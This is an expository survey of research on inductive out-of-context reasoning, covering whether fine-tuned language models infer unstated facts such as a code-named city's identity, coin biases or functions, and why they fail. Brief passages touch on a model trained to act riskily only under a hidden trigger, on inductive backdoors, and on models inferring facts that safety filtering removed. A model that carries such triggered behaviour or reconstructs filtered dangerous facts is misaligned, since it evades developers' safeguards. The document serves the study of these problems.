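# Which latent structures language models fail to infer from scattered fine-tuning evidence

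## What it means to infer a latent from training examples, and what counts as failing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a vast, general collection of writing (pretraining), and can then train it further on a smaller set of examples for a narrower purpose (fine-tuning). Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with a target answer. The training procedure, gradient descent, adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) in small steps that make the target answer more probable. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, which in most of the experiments below is a finished chat model.

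A latent is a fact, value or rule that many fine-tuning examples depend on but none of them states. A model performs inductive out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) when it infers a latent from these examples and later uses it in a conversation where none of them appears. The reasoning is inductive because the evidence is spread across many examples, and out-of-context because the prompt (the model's "context") contains none of it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and showed that models can do this on a range of small tasks, though unreliably.

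Most leading AI laboratories filter their training text for safety (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*), but the remaining text may still imply a fact they removed. Treutlein and colleagues built their tasks as a first test of whether a model would infer such a fact from the hints that remain.

### City 50337

In the best known of these tasks, the researchers gave Paris the code name City 50337 and fine-tuned two OpenAI chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to give its distance and compass direction from other cities. One training example gives its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a ring around Sydney. A distance from Santiago narrows this to two points, and a third distance usually shows which is correct. No example identifies City 50337 as Paris or places it in France. After training, the researchers ask in a new conversation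 what country City 50337 is in, or which dish people commonly eat there, and the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Every known city in the comparisons lies at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model cannot infer the hidden city's location from a nearby one. The researchers add up to 200 km of random error to each distance and then round it, so that the model cannot match it to a figure memorised in pretraining. Each hidden city is compared with 500 known cities, with one distance question and one direction question per known city, each phrased five ways. The model is trained on five hidden cities together (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), and each fine-tuning run uses new code names. The model gets some help from an instruction at the start of every conversation, which explains that a GPS company encodes real cities with ID numbers and so reveals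 what kind of thing the latent is.

Whatever the model learns about City 50337 has to end up in its weights, most of which sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W as it was and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide matrix with r rows. Together, B and A form a LoRA adapter of rank r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 trains about 524,000 parameters, while full fine-tuning would train nearly 17 million. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

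### The formal setup

Treutlein and colleagues write z for the latent and Z for the set of values it might take. In the running example z is Paris. Two procedures generate text from z. The first, φ_T, produces the training documents, and the second, φ_E, produces the test questions:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ∈ D ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The model trains on D and then answers the questions in Q. For this to test inductive OOCR, the questions must differ in form from the documents in D, the prompt must contain nothing from D, and answering well must require having learned z. The questions can also require knowledge from pretraining, and usually do. For example, the distances contain no information about what Parisians eat, so the model has to combine the latent with what it already knew about France.

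Reflection questions, such as "What function does f compute?", ask for z directly. The model either picks from a list or writes its own answer, called a free-form answer. Other questions, such as the one about food, require z but don't ask for it.

The requirement that only a model that has learned z can do well is hard to guarantee. Paris is a popular answer to any question about an unnamed city, so a model that learned nothing might give it anyway. Much of the experimental design deals with this problem.

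### Five tasks

| Task | Latent | Training example | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Distance from City 50337 to Sydney → 16,900 km | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads with probability 0.7 | `print(KLS.flip())` → H | In 100 flips of KLS, are 70 heads likelier, or 80? |
| Functions | f(x) = ⌊x/3⌋ | `print(f(19))` → 6 | What function does f compute? |
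| Mixture of Functions | The pair x − 1 and 3x, with no name for either | "Map the input to the output": 76 → 75, 45 → 44, −19 → −20 | Which of these five functions could have produced the outputs? |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | `print((X2 + X3 + X1) % 2)` → 1 | What is the value of X2? |

The letters f and X1 stand in for the random strings in the real prompts. Uninformative labels like those strings and City 50337 are code names.

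The tasks test different abilities. Locations relies on geographic knowledge that the model already has. In Coins, a single example gives almost no evidence of a coin's bias, because a coin that favours heads still lands tails quite often, so the model has to average over many flips. The 19 latents in Functions come from a wider space, ranging from the identity and x + 14 to rules such as −5x + 3. In Parity Learning, a standard hard problem in learning theory, the model has to determine whether a sum of 0/1 variables is odd or even, and each example sums four to six draws from a pool of eight variables.

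Mixture of Functions removes the code name. For each training document, the researchers pick one of two functions at random and show three inputs with their outputs. Nothing tells the model that there are two functions or which one produced the outputs. Unlabeled data from several rules form a mixture. The task exists because the code name might help the model a lot in the other four tasks, by giving it something to attach the latent to and signaling that there is a latent to infer.

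The amount of data also varies, from 6,000 documents in Mixture of Functions to 96,000 in Functions. Functions is the one exception to the rule against training on test-like questions. For eight of the 19 functions, the training data also included examples of adding and composing functions, and the test was whether the model could do the same with the other eleven.

Treutlein and colleagues say they chose tasks and questions to demonstrate the ability, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often a model would infer an arbitrary latent. Failures on the same tasks are more informative, because they occurred even though the setup favoured success.

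The researchers fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's commercial service, which did not disclose its training method, and used LoRA only for runs of Parity Learning on Llama 3, Meta's openly available model. Nobody can now repeat the GPT runs as they were, so later work has to use other models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, including fine-tuned versions, and says the company's remaining fine-tuning customers can start no new jobs after January 6, 2027. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reran Locations and Functions on Google's Gemma 3 12B with adapters of rank 64. They found that an adapter often does little more than add one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations.

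### What a score has to beat

A test score is the probability that the model answers correctly. For answers longer than one token (roughly, a word or part of one), the researchers estimate this probability by sampling repeatedly. They then average the scores over runs, so an average of 50% can mean that each run answers correctly half the time, or that half the runs always answer correctly and the other half never do.

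The model before fine-tuning is too weak a baseline for free-form questions. A chat model that hasn't been fine-tuned will mostly refuse to say which city City 50337 is, because it has never seen the name, so its score is close to zero. Fine-tuning could raise that score just by teaching the model to give short, confident answers. The model would start guessing Paris and would sometimes be right, so it would appear to have inferred something even if it had learned nothing about any hidden city.

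Treutlein and colleagues therefore use a harder baseline for most questions. They keep the correct answer fixed and shuffle the code names in the prompt. If the model says Paris about as often for City 76881 as for City 50337, then its saying Paris for City 50337 is no evidence of inference. In idealised form, let there be K code names c₁ to c_K, let aᵢ be the right answer for cᵢ, and let P(aᵢ | cⱼ) be the probability that the model answers aᵢ when the question is about cⱼ. Then

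score = (1/K) Σᵢ P(aᵢ | cᵢ)  and  baseline = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(aᵢ | cⱼ)

If a model always names one of the 19 functions, its probabilities over the 19 answers add up to 1 for each code name. The double sum is therefore 19, and the baseline is 19/19², or 1/19, about 5%. This baseline is the same for a perfect model and for one that answers x + 14 to everything, but the perfect model scores 1 and the other scores 1/19, the same as its baseline. If a model sometimes gives an answer outside the list, its baseline drops below 1/19 and becomes easier to beat.

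Shuffling does not work for every question. Mixture of Functions has no code names to shuffle, so for most of its questions the researchers compare with the correct answers from runs with other pairs of functions. For multiple-choice questions in Locations, they compare with the untrained model. It seldom refuses when it only has to pick a letter, and its choices reveal biases in the list of options. For example, an untrained model tends to pick France from a list of France and its neighbours because it favours the country in the middle of the group, so the researchers listed the neighbours of Belgium instead.

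A model that beats the baseline has learned to link the right answer to the right code name to some degree, but it may still be unreliable. If it gives the correct definition 15% of the time, against a baseline of 5%, it has inferred something about the function, but a user who asked once would still probably get a wrong answer. "Failure" can therefore mean no gain over the baseline, or a real gain that is too small to rely on. The two need different explanations, and a claim that a model "can" infer some latent is often compatible with the second kind of failure.

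### Four places where a run can fail

Between the training data and a correct statement of the latent, a run can fail at any of four places:

1. The data do not determine the latent.
2. The model does not learn the training task.
3. The model learns the training task but cannot use the latent elsewhere.
4. The model can use the latent but cannot state it.

Whether the data determine the latent is a question of statistics, and one can often answer it without training any model. In Coins, one test asks the model to tell a bias of 0.7 from a bias of 0.8. The best possible rule counts the heads H in n flips and chooses 0.8 when H reaches some threshold τ. If both biases are equally likely at the outset, the chance of error is

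½ P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ P(H < τ | 0.8)

Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes 122 flips to bring this below 10% and 200 to bring it below 5%. The training set held 1,500 examples for each coin, so a shortage of flips cannot explain a model's failure on this test. The data for City 50337 are also ample, since someone who combined 500 distances with random errors of up to 200 km could place the city to within roughly ten kilometres.

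The design of Parity Learning could easily have made the latent impossible to infer. If its examples had summed only four or six variables, the true assignment and its opposite, with every 0 and 1 swapped, would have fitted the data equally well, and no learner could have told which was true. Swapping turns a sum s of n variables into n − s, which has the same parity as s when n is even. The examples with five variables rule out the opposite assignment because swapping changes the parity of their sums.

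Researchers test whether a model has learned the training task with new examples of the same kind, such as distances from City 50337 to cities that were not in the training set. A model can learn the task only partly. In Coins, the models learned biases that were too strong, giving heads a probability of over 90% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. If a model then gives the wrong bias when asked, its answer may accurately reflect what it learned in training.

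A model can also do well on the training task without learning the latent in a form it can use for anything else. The inputs in Functions are the 198 integers from −99 to 98, and the model sees each one about 13 times per function. It could in principle memorize all 198 answers and predict every one correctly without learning a rule it could apply or describe. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it got nearly every new example of that kind right. But it did worse than the base model on questions about its own trigger. Answering those questions required the model to report on itself, so the result does not show whether it could have used the latent in some other way.

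Some questions test whether a model can use the latent without asking the model to state it. In Functions the model has to find an input that produces a given output, and in Coins it has to bet either 25 or 75 on heads. A model that answers these correctly but fails the reflection questions may have inferred the latent without being able to put it into words, though two other explanations have to be ruled out. The model may know only the direction of a coin's bias, which is enough for the bet, while the reflection question asks for the number. Or fine-tuning may have led it to answer in the wrong format. After thousands of parity examples whose answers were all 0 or 1, some models answered other kinds of question with an integer when something else was called for, which counts as an error even if the model has inferred the latent. To restore normal answering, the researchers put a few solved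 examples with unrelated variables before several of the parity questions.

A wrong answer alone does not show where the model went wrong. When Treutlein and colleagues used Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are some 350 km apart, so the data were enough to tell them apart. The researchers attributed the error to a strong preference for well-known cities from pretraining, and therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment. The distances that the model predicts would help locate the failure. If they fit Istanbul, the model never properly learned the training task. If they fit Ankara, it learned where the city is and went wrong afterwards, and questions about the country's capital or the local sights would then test whether it could use the location at all.

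## Four explanations of why models fail

GPT-3.5's misidentification of the hidden Ankara as Istanbul could have four explanations. A stronger model might have relied on the distances instead of favoring famous cities. GPT-3.5's representation of Ankara may have been too weak for it to make the connection during training. Other training settings, or another way of asking, might have produced the right answer. Some latents may also be too hard for any model trained this way to infer, though that is unlikely to be the problem for a city, since the same training worked for Paris and Tokyo.

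These diagnoses correspond to four general explanations of failure: weak base models, missing concepts, unsuitable training or testing conditions, and computational hardness. Each has different implications for how long the failures will last. If the cause is weak base models, today's failures will disappear as models improve. If the cause is unsuitable conditions, a better training run could fix some failures now, with the same model. Missing concepts would cause models to keep failing on whatever pretraining did not cover, and computational hardness would cause failures that no increase in scale can fix.

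### Weak base models

Treutlein and colleagues hold this view tentatively. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and they write that the ability "may improve with scale". But the two models may also differ in architecture and fine-tuning method, so they say that isolating the effect of scale would take more careful experiments. They also describe the ability as least reliable when smaller models learn complex structures, which is where failures should be most common if models fail mainly because they are too weak.

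The best argument for the view rests on the number of steps a model must get right at once. To say what people eat in City 50337, it must place the city correctly, link that place to Paris, link Paris to France and recall French food, all without writing anything down. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises the total to 81%. A moderately better model may therefore be able to infer a latent that now looks out of reach.

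The weaker version of this view, that better base models succeed more often on average, is compatible with all the other explanations. The stronger version is that for any latent the data determine, some better base model will infer it. Only the stronger version implies that every failure is temporary. A rising average cannot establish it, because a new model could improve on nine latents and stay at zero on the tenth.

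It is also unclear which kind of strength matters. Language models do much of their best reasoning in writing, which these tests do not allow. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, suggests that in inductive cases some of the reasoning may take place during training, as the model learns a way to compress the data. *Connecting the Dots* supports this with an experiment that put up to 200 training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model essentially failed at Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, although the researchers made no special effort to improve its performance with prompting. The paper concludes that the inference probably happens during fine-tuning, because a model that cannot infer the latent from 200 examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from examples it recalls when a question arrives. If this is right, much of the inference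 happens through gradient descent, and a base model that reasons better in writing need not be any better at OOCR, though one with richer internal representations might be.

### Missing concepts

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already represents the latent and that other parts of the model already use that representation to answer questions, so fine-tuning only has to steer the model towards it. In Locations, that would mean making the code name trigger the model's existing concept of Paris. They propose this because a steering vector could often replace a whole adapter, but they call the hypothesis "fuzzy".

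A simplified version shows why it could account for such surprising generalisation. Let h be the model's internal activation where it reads the code name, and let training add a vector v to h while leaving the rest of the model alone. The training loss over n examples is then

L(v) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h + v)

where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its answer. Suppose that for some vector u, the activation h + u affects the later layers as the word "Paris" would. If predictions improve steadily as v approaches u, they improve for Sydney, Santiago and every other known city together, so the gradients from separate examples add up. A vector that helps only with Sydney gets support from only a few examples. Once v is close to u, the model can also name the country and the food, because it answers those questions with layers that the training never changed.

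*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) tested the steering-vector account on models trained to write insecure code or to get a conversation partner to say a particular word. It concluded that the models' ability to describe their own behaviour is a simple linear feature that a vector can turn up or down. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that correct generalisation from new facts and hallucination share one mechanism, in which the model deduces implications by associating concepts. If inductive cases work similarly, a model with no good concept of the latent should often settle on a related concept it does have, much as GPT-3.5 settled on Istanbul.

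This explanation covers models that already have the concept. To explain failures, it also needs the claim that without the concept there is no u to find, so the model will never be able to state the latent. Wang and colleagues do not make that claim. If it were true, it would reassure developers who filter dangerous material out of pretraining, since the filter might remove the concept along with the fact.

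Some evidence shows that prior knowledge at least makes learning faster. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on pairs of medical terms and their identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of abnormalities found in human disease. The strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a pair was whether it already had some knowledge of the pair that it could not reliably produce. Such knowledge probably narrows the search to a few likely pairings. But the training data stated each pair outright, so the result cannot show that a model needs prior knowledge to infer something unstated.

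A theoretical result counts against the strictest form of the view, that gradient descent is in principle limited to the concepts a network starts with. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a very simple kind of neural network can create a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the features already there. The number of examples required grows at most in proportion to the input dimension d, however many relevant features the network already has. But the network in the proof only has to predict, not describe its new feature. A language model might similarly learn a new feature and predict well with it, yet be unable to put it into words.

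The view is weakest on what counts as a ready concept. GPT-3.5 can discuss −5x + 3 when someone types it, so in a loose sense it has the concept. Yet the fine-tuned models struggled to define the more complex functions of this form, which multiply the input and then add a constant, so missing concepts in the loose sense cannot explain those failures. The failures fit better with a stricter sense, in which the model has a concept only if it has a single representation that other parts of it already use. But this explanation needs independent evidence that the representation is missing, because inferring that from the failures would be circular.

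A measure from information theory might help. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. Accuracy before training cannot separate the two, because the model may score zero either way. The proposed measure counts the bits that the model absorbs from the training answers. Before each example, the current model's probability for the answer determines what it costs to encode that answer, and the model then trains on the example. Subtracting what the same answers would cost under the final model gives the excess description length:

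EDL = Σᵢ log₂ [ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after i − 1 examples. An ideal learner that knows the hidden city is one of 10,000 initially equally likely cities, and knows what distances each would produce, needs at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits to learn which city is correct, however many examples it sees. Gradient descent wastes information and also has to teach the answer format, so real figures would be much higher. Still, if missing concepts explain the failures, a latent for which the model already has a concept should require far fewer bits than an equally complex latent without one.

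### Training and testing conditions

Many reported failures might come from the adapter, the prompt, the code name or the question format. None of the works discussed so far argues for this as a general explanation, but several report results that support it, and the reasoning behind it is strong.

A success is more informative than a failure. If a model infers a latent in one run, then the base model was strong enough, it had or could acquire the concepts it needed, and gradient descent could find the latent from that data. If a second run with the same base model and data fails, the cause must be something that differed between the runs.

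Wang and colleagues saw almost no OOCR on Functions and Locations when they trained adapters on every layer of Gemma, and clearly more when they trained a single adapter on one well-chosen layer. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* reports that the same training of GPT-4.1 generalised with some random seeds but not with others. Treutlein and colleagues say that their results can vary widely and depend on the prompt, especially for complex latents such as those in Mixture of Functions.

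With so much variation, a few runs can easily miss an ability that exists. If a fraction q of all possible runs would succeed, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In Mixture of Functions, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 twice on each pair of functions and GPT-4 once. Even if half of all runs on some pair would succeed, two runs would both fail a quarter of the time. If only one run in five would succeed, the researchers would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

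The same flexibility makes the explanation hard to refute, because there is always another setting to try. It becomes testable only if its defenders say in advance how much searching is enough and which changes they allow. Moving an adapter to another layer doesn't change the problem, but adding the definition of f to the training data would give away the answer. Training on test-like questions about other latents, as Treutlein and colleagues did with eight of their functions, is an intermediate case, because it may teach the model how to use what it has inferred without revealing the latents under test.

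### Computational hardness

Some problems remain hard even when the data determine the answer. A four-digit combination lock stays shut whether three digits are right or none, so no series of small improvements leads to the correct combination. Gradient descent depends on such improvements. It can locate City 50337 because a guess 300 km off predicts the distances better than a guess 3,000 km off. For a latent that behaves like the lock, all the wrong candidates predict the examples about equally badly, so the gradient contains almost no information about which way to move, even in a larger model.

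The number of possible answers matters a great deal. A lock with eight binary switches has only 256 settings, so a learner could find the right one more or less by trial and error. A lock with 40 switches has about 1.1 trillion. A model could therefore succeed on a small test problem and fail completely on a larger one of the same kind, even if both are equally familiar and asked about in the same way.

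This explanation applies learning theory to fine-tuned language models. Treutlein and colleagues do not attribute any failure to the hardness of parity, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct variable values an average probability of 80% on their small version of the problem.

Hardness results are better supported than the other explanations because they can be proved, but each proof covers only a specified family of latents and a specified way of learning. Fine-tuning may not meet the specification because, as *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning* emphasises, it starts from a network that already encodes information about related tasks. If pretraining has narrowed the likely combinations to a short list, the model no longer has to search all 1.1 trillion. The hardness explanation is therefore most convincing for latents that are effectively arbitrary, such as a long string of random bits, which pretraining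 doesn't help the model guess.

### Different explanations for different latents

A run succeeds only if gradient descent can find the latent, the base model can represent and use it, and the settings allow both. Each explanation can therefore be right about different latents. Inferring an obscure town might require a base model that knows more geography. If a model learns a function with one random seed but not another, the cause is the training conditions. A long random bit string might be impossible for any model to infer. Several obstacles can also affect the same latent. If both the adapter and the base model are inadequate, improving only the adapter would have no visible effect, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the adapter was never part of the problem.

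For a given latent, the explanations make different predictions about the effects of a stronger base model, more data, a more familiar latent and different training settings. It is hard to change only one of these at a time. A stronger base model usually has more concepts as well, so an improvement could support either the weak-model or the missing-concept explanation unless the latents are equally familiar to both models. More data usually means more training steps. Familiar latents are often simpler; for example, x + 14 is both more common than −5x + 3 and easier to calculate. Settings that suit one model may also make another perform worse, and Treutlein and colleagues chose theirs using GPT-3.5 alone. They left how many examples OOCR requires to future work.

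The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its pure form, for a latent that the data determine.

| Explanation | Stronger base model | More data | More familiar latent, equally complex | Different training or testing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base models | Success rises, eventually even for latents that now fail completely | Some help, but no substitute for a stronger model | Some help, which matters less as models improve | Small gains; weaker models still fail on complex latents |
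| Missing concepts | Success rises only where the new model has a concept that the old one lacked | Better predictions on the training task, but still no correct statement of the latent | A sharp rise once the model has a ready concept | Gains only for latents with a ready concept |
| Training and testing conditions | Little change once each model has suitable settings | Help only if the original run stopped too early | Little change under suitable settings | Many failures become successes with the same model and data |
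| Computational hardness | No change once the latent is large enough | Little help, because the extra examples are equally uninformative | No change, unless familiarity shortens the list of candidates | No change while the model still learns by gradient descent from the same kind of example |

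## Can a model find a latent for which it has no ready concept?

If missing concepts cause the failures, a model should infer familiar latents more easily than unfamiliar ones of the same complexity. The Functions and Locations tasks allow a rough check because, in each, the same model had to learn some latents that are common in pretraining text and some that are rare.

### Rare constants and two-part rules

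Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the Functions task ten times. About half of the 96,000 examples in each run were plain input-output pairs, about 2,500 per function. The rest were additional examples of eight of the functions in sums and compositions. For the free-form reflection question, the model had to write a one-line Python definition such as `lambda n: 3 * n + 2`. The researchers ran this code on a range of inputs and accepted it only if it computed the right function.

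GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with the two affine ones, 3n + 2 and −5n + 3, which multiply the input and then add a constant. Both were among the eight functions with extra training examples, so a shortage of examples is probably not the cause.

To test whether the model may have done well on the simple functions because they are common in pretraining text, the researchers used a second set of 20 functions that add or subtract a constant, often one in the hundreds. GPT-3.5 could define and invert even x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in pretraining text. Memorising outputs would not have helped it much, because inputs in this experiment ranged from −1999 to 1998, and more than half of them never appeared in the roughly 2,400 plain examples for each function.

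Rarity alone therefore does not explain the trouble with affine functions, and neither does the number of candidates. There are 2,001 integers from −1000 to 1000 (about 11 bits), but only 319 affine functions with an integer multiplier from −5 to 5 and an integer constant from −14 to 14 (about 8.3 bits).

The two sets of functions differ in form. Every function in the second set adds or subtracts a number, so the model could learn that form from all 20 together and then needed only one number for each code name. An affine function needs two numbers, one to multiply by and one to add, and only two of the 19 functions in the main experiment had that form. This difference fits the strict sense of a ready concept, in which the model must already have a single representation of the latent. But x + 883 also combines an operation and a number, so a defender of the strict view has to explain why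 that combination counts as ready and "triple it and add two" does not.

There are more ordinary explanations too. Partly correct answers such as 3n + 1 scored zero, so if the model got each of the two numbers right 60% of the time, independently, it would state the whole function correctly only 36% of the time. The arithmetic is also harder. During training, the correct rule helps the model only if it can calculate −5 × (−87) + 3 = 438 without writing down any steps, and GPT-3.5 may often have failed at that. Two functions are also a small sample, and the data are noisy, since GPT-3.5 failed to define x + 5 but often managed x − 1.

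### Ankara and Istanbul

The Locations task separates familiarity from complexity more cleanly because every latent is a named place. In the main experiment, which used five famous cities, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times on 25,225 examples. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, excluding refusals. They answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara.

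The data were more than good enough to tell the two apart. The uniform random error of up to 200 km in each distance has a standard deviation of 400/√12 ≈ 115 km, and rounding raises this to about 120 km. One distance gives the hidden city's position only along the line to the known city. If the known cities lie in all directions, 500 distances are worth about 250 measurements along each of the map's two axes:

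σ per axis ≈ 120 / √250 ≈ 7.6 km

This comes to about 11 km over both axes, a small fraction of the 350 km between Ankara and Istanbul. A learner that used the data well would also overcome any plausible preference for Istanbul, because each distance would multiply the odds in favour of Ankara by roughly eight. Five distances would outweigh a preference of 30,000 to one.

GPT-3.5 did not use the data well. In the main experiment, its typical error was 283 km on distances to cities it had not seen in training. A model that treated Ankara's code name as if it meant Istanbul, about 350 km away, would be off by about 350 |cos θ| km for a distant city at an angle θ to the line between the two. If the angles are evenly spread, the median error is 350 × 0.71 ≈ 250 km. So a model that confused the two cities could do about as well on the training task as GPT-3.5 did on Paris and Tokyo.

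The model may learn only an approximate location and choose the most familiar city in that area. If misplacing the city caused the whole 283 km error, the city would be about 400 km out of place, which is further than Istanbul is from Ankara. Alternatively, the model may learn the location well but make distance errors when it turns the location into numbers, then fail to name Ankara because Istanbul, the more famous name, is much more probable.

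Another observation seems at first to favour the second reading. London and Paris are only about 340 km apart, and Treutlein and colleagues report that the models could distinguish them, although they had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. Yet a blurred location would produce the same pattern. Say that the model's estimate has a standard deviation of 200 km on each axis and happens to fall exactly on the true city. The evidence then favours the true city over a rival 350 km away by a factor of

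exp(350² / (2 × 200²)) ≈ 4.6

This is enough to choose between London and Paris if the model initially considers them equally likely. It is not enough to choose Ankara over Istanbul if the model initially considers Istanbul more than about five times as likely. The blurred reading is somewhat more attractive because it explains all three observations without further assumptions, but the 283 km figure comes from the famous cities and may not apply to Ankara.

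Ankara is a poor example of a missing concept, because GPT-3.5 already has a concept of Ankara as the capital of Turkey. The model favored its stronger concept of a nearby city, which was possible only because it learned so little from the distances in training.

### New cities in the Atlantic

Testing a model on a concept it truly lacks requires a place it has never encountered. Park (2026) created such places in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on 5,075 real cities. The cities appeared only as ID numbers, and the models never saw their coordinates. Training used seven kinds of geometric problem, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. A model trained on all seven came to arrange the cities internally as a recognisable map of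 the world.

Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and fine-tuned this model on 100,000 examples of a single task that included them, mixed with earlier data to prevent forgetting. After training on the angle task, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on the distance task, it could use them only in that task.

The internal map showed the same difference. Park used 4,000 of the original cities to train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a city's coordinates from the model's activations, and then applied it to the new cities. In models fine-tuned on pairs of tasks, the probe's errors for the new cities were nearly ten times as large when one of the tasks was distance as when neither was. A model trained on the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the empty ocean did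 not cause the errors.

The angle result counts against the strictest version of the missing-concept view. The model had no concept of a city in the Atlantic, but it had a map, and gradient descent could add a new point to it. The distance result suggests that this depends on the training task, and distance prediction is the main task in Locations. GPT-3.5 may have succeeded with Paris because training could attach the code name to its existing concept of Paris. If so, a model trained on distances to a code-named random point in the Sahara might predict those distances well but fail to identify the country the point is in.

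That extrapolates from small models that cannot describe anything in words, and Park calls the findings correlational. In the Locations task, GPT-3.5 also trained on compass directions, which it learned perfectly. But in Park's experiments, adding a second task did not reliably make distance training work. Training on a pair of tasks that included distance gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone.

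### How an adapter can amount to one vector

Wang and colleagues looked for concepts that Gemma 3 12B already had, using their single-layer adapters, whose effect is easy to measure. The best layer for the adapter was the 2nd for the function 3x + 2, the 15th for Tokyo, and the 22nd for a model trained to prefer either risky or safe options.

At each token t, such an adapter adds a vector to the layer's output:

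Δₜ = γBAxₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input at that token. With rank 64, the adapter has 64 independent directions to work with and could add a different vector at every token. The researchers recorded what it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. They then compared all 780 pairs of these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1. The adapter was therefore adding multiples of one vector v, even to a passage about Nelson:

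Δₜ ≈ cₜv

To check that v was responsible for the adapter's effect, the researchers removed the adapter and added v manually, at its average size. For 3x + 2, this alone let the model answer questions about the function, though less reliably than with the adapter.

Finally, they replaced the adapter with a randomly initialized vector and trained only that vector on the same examples. In Functions and Locations, they added it only at the tokens of the code name, so the model could process the rest of the prompt as before. These vectors did at least as well as the adapters on every task except the one with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed.

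A reader of *Interim Research Report*, an earlier write-up of the work on risky and safe models, objected that a question such as "Which do you prefer, safety or risk?" closely resembles the choices in the training data. A vector that shifts those choices would therefore shift the answer too, and self-knowledge might require something more. One of the researchers agreed that the evidence was not conclusive. The objection is weaker for Locations, because naming a city has little in common with predicting a distance.

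### Learned vectors and the obvious concept vector

If training works by finding the model's existing concept of London, the trained vector should resemble that concept. Wang and colleagues built a vector for this concept by averaging the model's activations over many ordinary uses of "London" and subtracting its activation at the code name. Adding this vector to the activation at the code name turns it into a typical activation for London. In early layers, this worked well on the test questions. So the model has a usable concept of London, and moving the code name's activation onto it is enough to answer those questions well.

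But training did not find that vector. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious ones. In Functions, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five runs on the same function with different random seeds also produced vectors that bore little resemblance to each other.

Taken literally, the hypothesis that training finds the concept's own vector is then false. A looser version survives, in which many different vectors have the same effect on the rest of the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the mathematical reason. For small changes, adding v to an activation changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each component of the activation. If some vector v₀ has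 no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and nobody could tell v and v + v₀ apart by the model's behaviour. They can still look very different. If v₀ is perpendicular to v and k times as long, their cosine similarity is

cos(v, v + v₀) = 1 / √(1 + k²)

which is 0.32 for k = 3 and 0.10 for k = 10. Training has no reason to remove such an inert part, so different random starting points can leave different ones behind.

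Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. They steered two models towards or away from traits such as formality and politeness, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector made almost no difference. But the random vectors had length one, which may be short compared with the steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for each trait by two methods and found similar effects even when the two vectors were very different. In one case the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. Similar effects are surprising in that case and may mean that neither vector did much.

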